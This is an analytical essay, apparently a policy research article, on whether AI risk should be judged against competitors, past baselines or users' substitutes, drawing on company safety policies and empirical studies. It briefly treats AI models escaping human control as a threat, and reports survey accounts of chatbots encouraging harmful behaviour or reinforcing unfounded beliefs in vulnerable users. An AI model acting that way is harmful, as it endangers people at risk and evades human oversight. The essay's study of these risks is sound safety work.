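Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

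In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report. One threshold, for new biological and chemical weapons, still uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

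The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

Meta's February 2025 framework places a model in its most serious category only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that model. This is very close to the but-for test, so if either of two models would be enough for an attacker, neither belongs in the category. Microsoft's framework from the same month compares the company's models with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon's compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search.

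### When matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged

A company that relaxes its safeguards under one of these clauses needs to know that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections while still unsure whether its own model had passed the threshold that required them. Rivals' models are harder to judge, because companies keep some safeguards secret and an outsider can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour.

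For deliberate misuse, total harm stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. An attacker might try a famous chatbot and never learn that an obscure one would have been more helpful. Two models with different strengths might also help an attacker more than either would alone.

Accidental harm, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, is even less likely to stay the same, since it tends to grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one chatbot harms 12 in 10,000 of its million users, and a rival harms 15 in 10,000 of another million. If the safer chatbot relaxes its safeguards until it is as risky as the rival, 300 more of its users are harmed. Most of its users were never going to use the rival, so the relevant baseline for them is the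 chatbot they already had, with its safeguards intact.

Some dangers add up across models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second model nearly doubles the danger, so its developer can't excuse the increase by arguing that the danger already existed.

### The case for comparing with today's world

Relative baselines can still be the right choice. A regulator who can ban only one product needs to know what that ban would change. If every user would move to an equally risky rival, the ban would protect nobody, and users would lose whatever they preferred about the banned product. A comparison with the internet of 2023 would not show this, because the regulator cannot bring that internet back.

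Anthropic makes a stronger version of the argument, that restraint by one company would do harm. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument depends on how much one company's pause would slow its competitors or encourage them to pause too. A company that wants to keep selling its product has an incentive to assume that this effect would be small.

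Comparing a new system with the one it replaces can also spare evaluators some of the work of establishing true outcomes. Chen and colleagues, whose *MARIA* framework makes this comparison, point out that evaluators often can't establish the outcomes needed to calculate absolute risk. Those outcomes may arrive years later or never become known.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed at a past date ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. It also warns that companies may not be able to keep to such a standard if competitors accept weaker safeguards.

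### How small increases accumulate

The main objection to relative baselines is that they can permit a large rise in risk through a series of small steps. Suppose a company may release a new version as long as it is no more than 5% riskier than the last. If the company uses the whole allowance ten times, the risk rises by about 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

In the invented example, the chatbot's risk would rise from 12 to about 19.5 per 10,000, or from 1,200 to 1,955 cases among a million users. No release would add more than 93 cases over the previous version, but the harm added over a world without chatbots would grow from 120 cases to 875. A 63% rise in the chatbot's risk makes its marginal harm more than seven times as large because the risk of the substitutes stays the same.

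The amount of added risk the rule allows also depends on how a company divides up its releases. A developer would break the limit by releasing something 63% riskier all at once, but could reach the same level of risk over ten smaller releases without breaking it. If the limit applied to each year instead of each release, the number of releases would not matter.

The same thing can happen across companies. Each may correctly judge that its own model adds little risk, even though the models together add a lot. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Alaga and Chen warn that the cumulative risk could become unacceptable while every model still looks safe compared with the last. Williams and colleagues add that standards could fall suddenly if one careless release prompted several companies to relax their safeguards together.

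OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's would limit part of this process. Two companies with this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But both could still weaken their safeguards in response to a third company that had no such rule, and the condition sets no limit on how far.

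These arguments show what relative rules allow, but not that chatbots have become more dangerous. A new version can also be safer than the last. Ten releases that each cut the risk by 5% would lower it by about 40%.

### Two baselines, a fixed date and a cap

The simplest remedy is to report results against both baselines. After the ten releases, the developer would have to publish both the 875 cases added compared with a world without chatbots and the 93 added by the latest version. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least say which baseline they use and share more about what drives the risk. Anthropic's current policy partly provides for reporting both. GovAI's review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company's regular risk reports cover overall as well as marginal risk. However, publishing an alarming total does not prevent a company from releasing the model.

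Another remedy is to fix the date of the baseline, so that each new version has to meet the same standard as the last. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea of these safety policies in 2023, explains that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on reducing risk, since falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. A standard that drops whenever a competitor is careless would put less pressure on them. The drawback of a fixed date is that the earlier conditions get harder to reconstruct each year, as search engines add AI answers and fewer people remain unaffected by AI.

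A cap on the total would stop the gradual rise directly. In the invented example, a limit of 13 per 10,000 would allow one increase of 5%, to 12.6, and block the next, to 13.23. But a cap on the chatbot's own cases could also prevent a move that reduces harm overall. If another 200,000 people left the forum for the original chatbot, the chatbot would gain 240 cases and the forum would lose 400, so 160 fewer people would be harmed. A cap on the harm added over a fixed baseline would not prevent that move.

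A combined cap on several companies also needs someone to set it, divide it among them and enforce it. Alaga and Chen ask developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but no single developer controls that total. Anthropic concludes in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by outside bodies overseeing all the relevant developers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a more modest voluntary approach, in which each developer commits to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and shares enough information for others to do the same. That could keep a company from falling below the standard, but it wouldn't help much if the standard were too low.

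### A harmful substitute as a standard of conduct

A separate objection, which applies even if the total never rises, is that the harm a substitute would do can be the right thing to subtract when estimating an effect but a poor guide to how a company should behave. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also note that if a worker developed cancer after asbestos exposure at five mines, some courts would hold all five liable, even if exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it.

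The forum in the invented example shows how low such a standard can be. It harms 20 in 10,000 of its users, so a chatbot that harmed 19 in 10,000 would prevent 20 cases among the 200,000 people who would otherwise have used the forum. If a cheap change to the chatbot would lower its risk to 9 in 10,000, failing to make it would leave 200 preventable cases among the same people. The forum's record is a good reason not to send them back to it, but the developer should still make the change.

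A relative standard can also be demanding if it compares against a safe alternative. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Anthropic has made a weaker commitment of this kind. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and that it could match that protection at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

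## Finding out what users would have done instead

The substitute mix in the invented example (50% search, 20% forum, 30% nothing) was an assumption. A real evaluator has to estimate it. Competition economists face a similar problem when they want to know which products compete, and they use a measure called the diversion ratio, which is the share of use leaving one product that goes to a particular alternative:

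*diversion ratio from A to B = increase in use of B ÷ decrease in use of A*

In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid people to spend less time on Facebook. Participants' Facebook use fell by 56.0 minutes a day and their YouTube use rose by 4.7 minutes. The diversion ratio from Facebook to YouTube, which is the share of the lost Facebook time that went to YouTube, was therefore 4.7 ÷ 56.0, or about 8%. The ratios for all the alternatives add up to 100% if those alternatives include everything else a person might do.

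A substitute mix is a complete set of diversion ratios, including one for doing nothing, but it is measured in people rather than minutes. Someone who gives up an hour with a chatbot and spends five minutes on a hospital website instead counts as having found a substitute, even though most of the hour went elsewhere. The ratio also depends on why use fell. A small payment to use the chatbot less mainly removes the minutes people value least, which are unlikely to include those spent on an emergency. An evaluator considering withdrawing the chatbot entirely needs to know where all the use would go.

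### Asking users

The cheapest method is to ask users. In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 353 American adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support whether they could confide in anyone else about their mental health if chatbots were no longer available. According to Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025), 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, 17% said they had nobody, and 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for mental health. The margin of error was 6.8 percentage points.

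People may be unwilling to talk to those available to them, so these answers don't establish that three-quarters of users would otherwise talk to another person. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to.

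Professional care wasn't always a substitute either. In the same survey, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Yet 28% of participants had turned to AI because they thought their problem wasn't serious enough for a professional, and 21% because they feared what might happen if they told one. One worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to care for a husband with Alzheimer's disease. People like this could truthfully tell Verasight they had someone to talk to, and still tell nobody about their problem if the chatbot disappeared. A survey that counts them under "friends" or "therapist" underestimates the share who would do nothing.

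People are also bad at predicting their own behaviour. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, argues that surveys record what users believe they do, and that the gap between belief and behaviour tends to be largest when technology is changing quickly. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years may not remember what she did before, and she can easily tell a pollster that she would see a doctor even if she wouldn't.

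Asking about a particular occasion should reduce these errors. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study of knowledge workers who went without chatbots. Each time they wanted to use one, they wrote down the prompt they had in mind, how hard the task was, and how they had solved it or would solve it without the chatbot. Each day, they also reported whether they had been unable to complete any tasks. Their answers were therefore about real needs they still remembered. It would probably be harder to ask someone in a crisis to keep such a diary.

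### Watching people take up chatbots

Another approach is to see what people do less of once they start using a chatbot. Three groups of researchers have done this with data from Comscore, a company that records the web browsing of a large panel of American households. They reached different conclusions about whether chatbots replace search engines.

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 households that started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. It dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use, and compared each household with others that adopted later. This avoids comparing chatbot users with people who never wanted one, but it assumes that the two groups' browsing would have followed the same trend without chatbots.

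Searches changed little at first. From the 20th week after adoption, households made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 22% from the earlier average of 32.7. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no change to a fall of 43%. Searches phrased as questions fell by a third. Padilla and colleagues found no significant fall in searches that only name a website, as one would expect if people still used Google to reach their bank. But their estimate for these searches is a fall of 30%, so the difference between the two kinds of search is less clear than that result suggests.

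The results for forums are even less certain. Visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 69% among the 287 panel members who used it, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect for Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. That interval runs from a fall of about 77% to a rise of more than 200%, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing from it about how many chatbot users would otherwise have gone to Reddit.

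Counting posts gives a more precise result. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly. Their monthly posts rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to control communities after ChatGPT's release, and the confidence interval excludes a fall larger than 3.4%. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found a 25% fall in questions on Stack Overflow within six months of the release.

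Even so, some ChatGPT users might have asked on Reddit if they hadn't had ChatGPT. If people who switched to ChatGPT had written 3% of the posts and all stopped posting, the fall would fit within the interval. New members could also have replaced them. Many people read forums without posting, so they could leave without changing the number of questions.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, reached a different conclusion about search. They followed 4,394 people for twelve weeks before and after they took up a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searches rose around the time of adoption and then drifted down, while the number of different websites they visited rose and stayed higher. Gholami and colleagues suggest that chatbots can complement search, but warn that their estimates become very noisy in the last few weeks.

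The most recent of the three studies, Shi, Gu and Zhu's *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), helps explain the disagreement because it found both patterns. It used data from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could already search the web for some users. Compared with an average of 35 searches a week, the 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT made about 9 more a week in the first four weeks and about 14 fewer (39%) in weeks 20 to 30. A study that stops after twelve weeks could easily find only the rise, while one that concentrates on later months would find the fall.

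The early rise in searches may have little to do with the chatbot. People often take up a new tool because they have a new problem, such as finding a job, and they would have searched more anyway. When the job hunt ends, their searches fall again. Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't remove this confounding, because the later adopters don't yet have the problem that will lead them to adopt the chatbot.

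To get around this, Shi and colleagues used a change whose timing users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini, Google's chatbot, but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, while conventional searches showed no detectable overall change. But searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched little before. They rose by an estimated 2.9 a week among heavier searchers, though this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

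Treating the 36% as a diversion ratio would be a mistake. The households that had searched little gained only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, so a literal calculation gives 34 fewer searches for every extra session. One long conversation can replace several searches, and sessions that people would have had anyway may have replaced more of them once ChatGPT could look things up, but 34 is still too many to be explained by searches simply being replaced by the extra sessions. Access to web search in ChatGPT probably reduced searching for some people, but the result doesn't show what share of chatbot users would search if they lost access to the chatbot.

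All three estimates also come from desktop computers, so they miss questions that people type into their phones. Browsing records wouldn't show whether someone had asked a relative or decided to stop worrying. People who lost access to a chatbot would not necessarily go back to what they used before it. Someone who gave up a forum in 2023 may have forgotten the password, and a search engine in 2026 may itself answer with AI.

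### Taking a product away

Removing access comes closer to answering the evaluator's question. For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022), Aridor recruited 410 people, mostly through university laboratories, and put parental control software on their Android phones. The software blocked either Instagram or YouTube for one or two weeks while Aridor tracked what participants did instead.

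People who lost Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps and about 10% more on messaging and similar apps, although the messaging increase was only marginally significant. People who lost YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps, with no detectable increase in other entertainment apps. An evaluator who assumed that people replace one video service with another would have missed this. Total phone use fell in both groups, so some of the time went to something other than phone apps.

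Goodman and colleagues ran larger experiments in 2023, with 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users. For four weeks, they offered half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from their use. The table gives rounded figures for how users spent the time they freed up.

| Where the time went | Time leaving Facebook | Time leaving Instagram |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Away from the phone | 39% | 29% |
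| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| The other of the two apps | 5% | 13% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Everything else | 19% | 7% |

Time away from the phone, which can include time on a computer, is the largest category in both columns. Its margin of error is about 18 percentage points for Facebook and 29 for Instagram. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta, which owns both apps, in an antitrust case where the company benefited from evidence that it had many competitors. Meta didn't fund the paper, and random assignment protects the basic comparison.

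The experiments' results also depend heavily on who takes part. The volunteers included too many people who used both apps, and these people switched between them more readily. When Goodman and colleagues weighted the sample to match Meta's records of its users, the diversion ratio from Instagram to Facebook fell from 21% to 13%.

Outages remove a product without the need to recruit volunteers. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours on 4 October 2021. In tracking data from the United States and Spain, Valet found that users spent the largest share of the lost time on other social media and messaging services. They spent a substantial share off their devices, especially in the United States. People who already used alternatives switched at about ten times the rate of people who did not. Among the heaviest users of Meta's services, some of the shift lasted at least four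 weeks.

Chatbot outages suggest that some users would move to rivals. When ChatGPT failed on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025), which gives no source for the figures. People who searched for a rival may not have used it, and if searches for these rivals were low to begin with, they would still be low after doubling. The figures also don't show what share of ChatGPT's users switched, searched the web or waited.

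The main weakness of short outages as evidence is that users can wait for them to end. A person with a report to write can put it off until the chatbot returns, but after a permanent withdrawal she would have to find another way to write it. An outage at one company also leaves the other chatbots running, so it can inform the decision to withdraw one product but is weak evidence of what people would do without any chatbots.

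### When one person leaves and when everyone does

Aridor's participants lost Instagram while their friends kept it. If everyone had lost it, their friends would have switched to alternatives too, making those alternatives more attractive. Aridor therefore considers his estimates a lower bound on the substitution that a longer, general shutdown would produce.

*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, according to BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title. The researchers randomly assigned each person to YouTube, Instagram or Snapchat, and asked for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their assigned app. Each person answered for three situations: TikTok stays available, only that person loses it, or everybody loses it.

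If people demand more money to give up Instagram once TikTok is gone, Instagram has become more valuable to them and is probably a substitute for TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the value of the other apps rose substantially more when an app was banned for everyone than when only one person left it. Which apps appear to be substitutes could even differ between the two situations.

This matters less for a private conversation with a chatbot, which doesn't depend on having friends there, but some of the chatbot's substitutes do depend on how many other people use them. A forum that has lost members may be a poor place for one returning user, but a better one if thousands return together. Therapists and patient friends, by contrast, can help one more person more easily than a whole city. An experiment that takes a chatbot away from a few hundred people would therefore be a good guide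 to the effects of closing a few accounts, but could give the wrong mix of substitutes for a national ban.

### Use that replaces nothing

Some chatbot use is new, such as questions people would never have bothered a friend with and requests for things a search engine can't produce. In a separate panel of 308 Chrome users, Gholami and colleagues classified about 32% of chatbot conversations as creative or generative, such as producing new text. Some of those people would otherwise have written the text themselves or asked a colleague, so the 32% isn't an estimate of new use. A study that measures only the drop in searches would miss those alternatives.

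Use that would not have happened without the chatbot should be counted as "nothing" in the mix of alternatives. An evaluator who measures only the activities that chatbots displace may accidentally leave it out. In the invented example, this evaluator would drop the 30% who would have done nothing and rescale search and the forum to 71% and 29%. The average risk without the chatbot would then appear to be 12.9 per 10,000 instead of 10.8, and a chatbot that adds 120 cases would appear to prevent 86.

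New use can also come from people who would have done something else without the chatbot. A man who would have searched once about a pain in his chest may ask a chatbot about it twenty times. If the evaluator counts conversations, nineteen of them seem to replace nothing. But all twenty concern the same risk to one person, so the share in the formula has to be a share of people.

### Use alongside search

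People often use a chatbot and a search engine together. In Gholami and colleagues' panel, sessions that involved only a chatbot were rare, and people who used both in one session visited more websites than they did when they only searched. Valet found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, people moved back and forth between chatbots and educational services more than between chatbots and any other category, but spent a smaller share of their time on educational services after they adopted a chatbot. One explanation is that they finished their work sooner.

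AI can also send people to forums. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Google excludes sexually explicit Reddit communities from these summaries, so the researchers used those communities as a comparison group. After the summaries expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones. The gains were largest in communities where people discussed opinions and personal experience. When Google added a mode for conversing with the AI, most of the extra gain in those communities disappeared. A conversation may satisfy people who would otherwise have clicked through to read the discussion.

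For someone who uses both search and a chatbot, the right comparison is between searching with the chatbot's help and searching without it. Suppose a woman reads a hospital's page about her symptoms, asks a chatbot to explain it, and then searches for a word in its answer. If the chatbot disappeared, she would still have the hospital's page, so search is her substitute even though her browsing record shows that she searched more because of the chatbot. The evaluator needs to know whether the chatbot's explanation made her safer or misled her.

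The harm a chatbot adds also depends on whether users check its answers. A wrong answer may do little harm to someone who checks it, but someone who stops there may never see the correction. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Some ChatGPT sessions without a recorded visit needed no website, and people can open one without clicking a link, so the figure doesn't measure how many users failed to check.

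### The average user and the user at risk

The most serious error is to measure what ordinary users would do instead and assume that the people who come to harm would do the same. Harm is rare in the invented example, at 12 per 10,000 users. A survey of 1,000 users could estimate the overall mix of alternatives to within about three percentage points, but it would include only one or two people who come to harm.

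Those people may also have a different experience with the chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced a belief without a basis in reality. Of those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44% reported at least one of these. Of those with such thoughts, 67% did, as did 19 of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits. These are users' own accounts and don't show that the chatbot made anyone worse, but they are a good reason not to assume that everyone faces the same risk.

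The original invented example assumed the same risk, 12 per 10,000, for every chatbot user. Suppose instead that people who would have gone to the forum are in more trouble than the rest, and that the chatbot serves them badly. The risk with the chatbot is then 28 per 10,000 for the would-be forum users, and 8 per 10,000 for both the would-be searchers and those who would have done nothing. The mix of substitutes and their risks stay the same.

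| What users would have done (invented numbers) | Users | Risk per 10,000 with the chatbot | Risk per 10,000 with the substitute | Cases the chatbot adds |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Searched | 500,000 | 8 | 10 | −100 (prevents 100) |
| Asked on the forum | 200,000 | 28 | 20 | 160 |
| Done nothing | 300,000 | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 12 | 10.8 | 120 |

The chatbot still has 1,200 cases and still adds 120. But it now adds 160 cases among would-be forum users, where it originally prevented 160, and prevents 100 among searchers, where it originally added 100. A developer who knew only the total might focus on making the chatbot better at answering factual questions, even though most of the added harm is among people who would otherwise have looked for others to talk to.

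The would-be forum users are 20% of all users but 47% of those who come to harm (560 of 1,200). An evaluator who wants to know what people at risk would have done therefore has to recruit them deliberately, as Varadarajan and colleagues did with people who had recent mental health problems. Weighting an ordinary sample by age, sex and hours of use, as Goodman and colleagues did, would correct the sample only as far as those characteristics predict who is at risk.

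An evaluator who knows exactly what share of users would have chosen each alternative can still greatly misestimate the harm the chatbot adds. Suppose 20% of users would have gone to the forum, where most visitors have mild problems and an average of 12 in 10,000 come to harm. The chatbot users who would have gone there have more serious problems, and their risk on the forum would have been 20 in 10,000. If the evaluator uses the forum's average instead, the estimate of cases that would have occurred there falls from 400 to 240, and the estimate of cases the chatbot adds rises from 120 to 280.

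## Experiments that give one group the substitute

Random assignment avoids this mistake. If an evaluator recruits people who use a chatbot and randomly assigns each of them to keep it or switch to a substitute, the two groups will have much the same mix of mild and serious problems. Any difference in how the groups fare that is larger than chance would produce then comes from the tools. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers compare the tools without any users.

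### Comparing answers without users

In a content audit, a researcher sends the same requests to a chatbot and a search engine and grades the responses. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checked whether seven AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Copilot, linked to malicious websites such as phishing pages. The researchers picked 100 harmful sites from security databases and had an AI model turn each site's text into five keywords and then into an ordinary question. They rated a response as high risk if it cited a malicious site without a warning, because the user was then one click away from an attack. In the February 2025 version of the study, 169 of the 700 keyword searches and 165 of the 700 questions produced high-risk responses, about 24% of each. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because every query came from a malicious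 site's own text.

The published version adds a comparison with traditional search engines, in which Luo and colleagues found the AI tools safer and more useful. But according to their conference slides, the AI tools became safer than the search engines after the researchers had emailed the companies about the problem. The result may therefore be partly due to the companies' response.

Sending identical requests is also a problem, because people often type keywords into a search engine and full questions into a chatbot. When Luo and colleagues replaced the keywords with questions, ChatGPT Search's high-risk responses fell from 12 to 5 per hundred, while those of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, rose from 32 to 40. An audit that uses the same wording for both tools may not match what users of either would see.

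Even a perfect audit would measure only content, not whether users click the link, believe the page and act on it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of written medical cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. No patients took part, so the test doesn't show how many people would have stayed at home because of the advice, or what they would have done after a web search.

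### Assigning people by chance

A trial of marginal harm should start with people who have the need in question. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, excluded people who rated their belief in their chosen theory below 50 out of 100. In a trial of marginal harm, the evaluator then asks each person what they would do without the chatbot and records the answer before randomly assigning anyone to a group. After following everyone for the same length of time, the evaluator compares the groups as originally assigned, including people who dropped out. Excluding them could make the groups less comparable, for example if the people in most distress left.

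The choice of control group sets the baseline. In the invented example of a million users, a trial that sent every control to the search engine would estimate 200 added cases, and one that sent them all to the forum would estimate 800 prevented cases. If the controls could use anything except a chatbot, and behaved as they would in ordinary life, the trial would estimate the marginal harm of 120 cases, and the evaluator would not need to know the substitute mix. The answers collected at the start would still be useful, because they allow a separate comparison between the two groups of, for example, people who would otherwise use the forum.

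Some experiments don't give the control group a substitute. In *Just the Facts*, the control group also talked to an AI, but about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. This comparison separates the effect of discussing a conspiracy theory from the effect of chatting with an AI. It doesn't show what would happen without the chatbot, because few people who wanted to discuss a conspiracy theory would otherwise have discussed those topics.

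In survey experiments on American crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, assigned people to ChatGPT, to Google or to no help. The ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than the Google users. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found a similar result in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the trials, reports that 2,858 people judged true and false claims about four political issues and then researched two of them with a chatbot or a search engine. Their knowledge of the issues they researched rose by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. On average, then, the chatbot neither misinformed people more than searching would have nor taught them much more. The trials are weaker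 evidence about people who spend months discussing politics with a chatbot.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written cases that described symptoms as if the reader had them. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

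People using a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The controls' odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, a ratio of 1.76 would mean that about 47% of the controls did, which is 1.4 times the rate.

The groups did not differ significantly in the level of care they chose. About 43% of all choices were correct, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is more than five percentage points, so the models could still have made people's choices somewhat better or worse.

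This baseline, each person's usual sources in the autumn of 2024, is close to the one needed to measure marginal harm. The main difference is that the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues used written cases to keep people safe, but someone reading about a headache feels no pain or fear, and the page already lists the symptoms.

The trial also shows that a content audit can mislead. When Bean and colleagues gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, and participants often left it out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to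 lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by another AI model, but this did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and how well they did on a case was unrelated to how well real people did on it.

### Help with dangerous skills

Trials of deliberate misuse have the same structure, but they measure what a person learns to do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Over eight weeks, 76 of them had access to the internet alone, and 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

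Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five with the internet alone (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

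In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The lack of a significant difference in the main result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, although the pooled estimate makes a very large effect unlikely.

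The control group represents an internet with no AI and no one to ask. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and let participants read forums but not post on them. They also switched off the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested how much the models could help a novice, but the marginal harm of the products on sale would also depend on how well those classifiers work.

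Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. An evaluator who surveyed only those without access would have missed the users' declining confidence.

### Company and emotional support

A companion chatbot might replace a friend, a game or an evening alone, and each of these would need a different control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared 183 people assigned to either text with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The researchers found no significant overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships.

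The control group played word games, which are also a solitary pastime. Ten minutes of either Replika or word games may replace ten minutes with a friend, so that loss cancels out when the groups are compared. The trial could detect harm from the conversations themselves, but not from the time they took up. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier trial in which the controls used AI and the internet as they normally would. That design measures the effect of additional chatbot use when people already have chatbots.

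A University of British Columbia trial compared a chatbot with both another person and a solitary activity. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The preprint *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports that the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result afterwards.

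The chatbot appears roughly neutral compared with the journal, but a student who uses it instead of texting a classmate loses the benefit of that contact. The average loss depends on how many students would otherwise have texted someone. If a fifth of them (an invented figure) would have done so and the rest would have done something like keeping a journal, students would miss out on an average reduction in loneliness of about 2%. The trial also supplied a willing classmate, whom a lonely student might not have found on their own.

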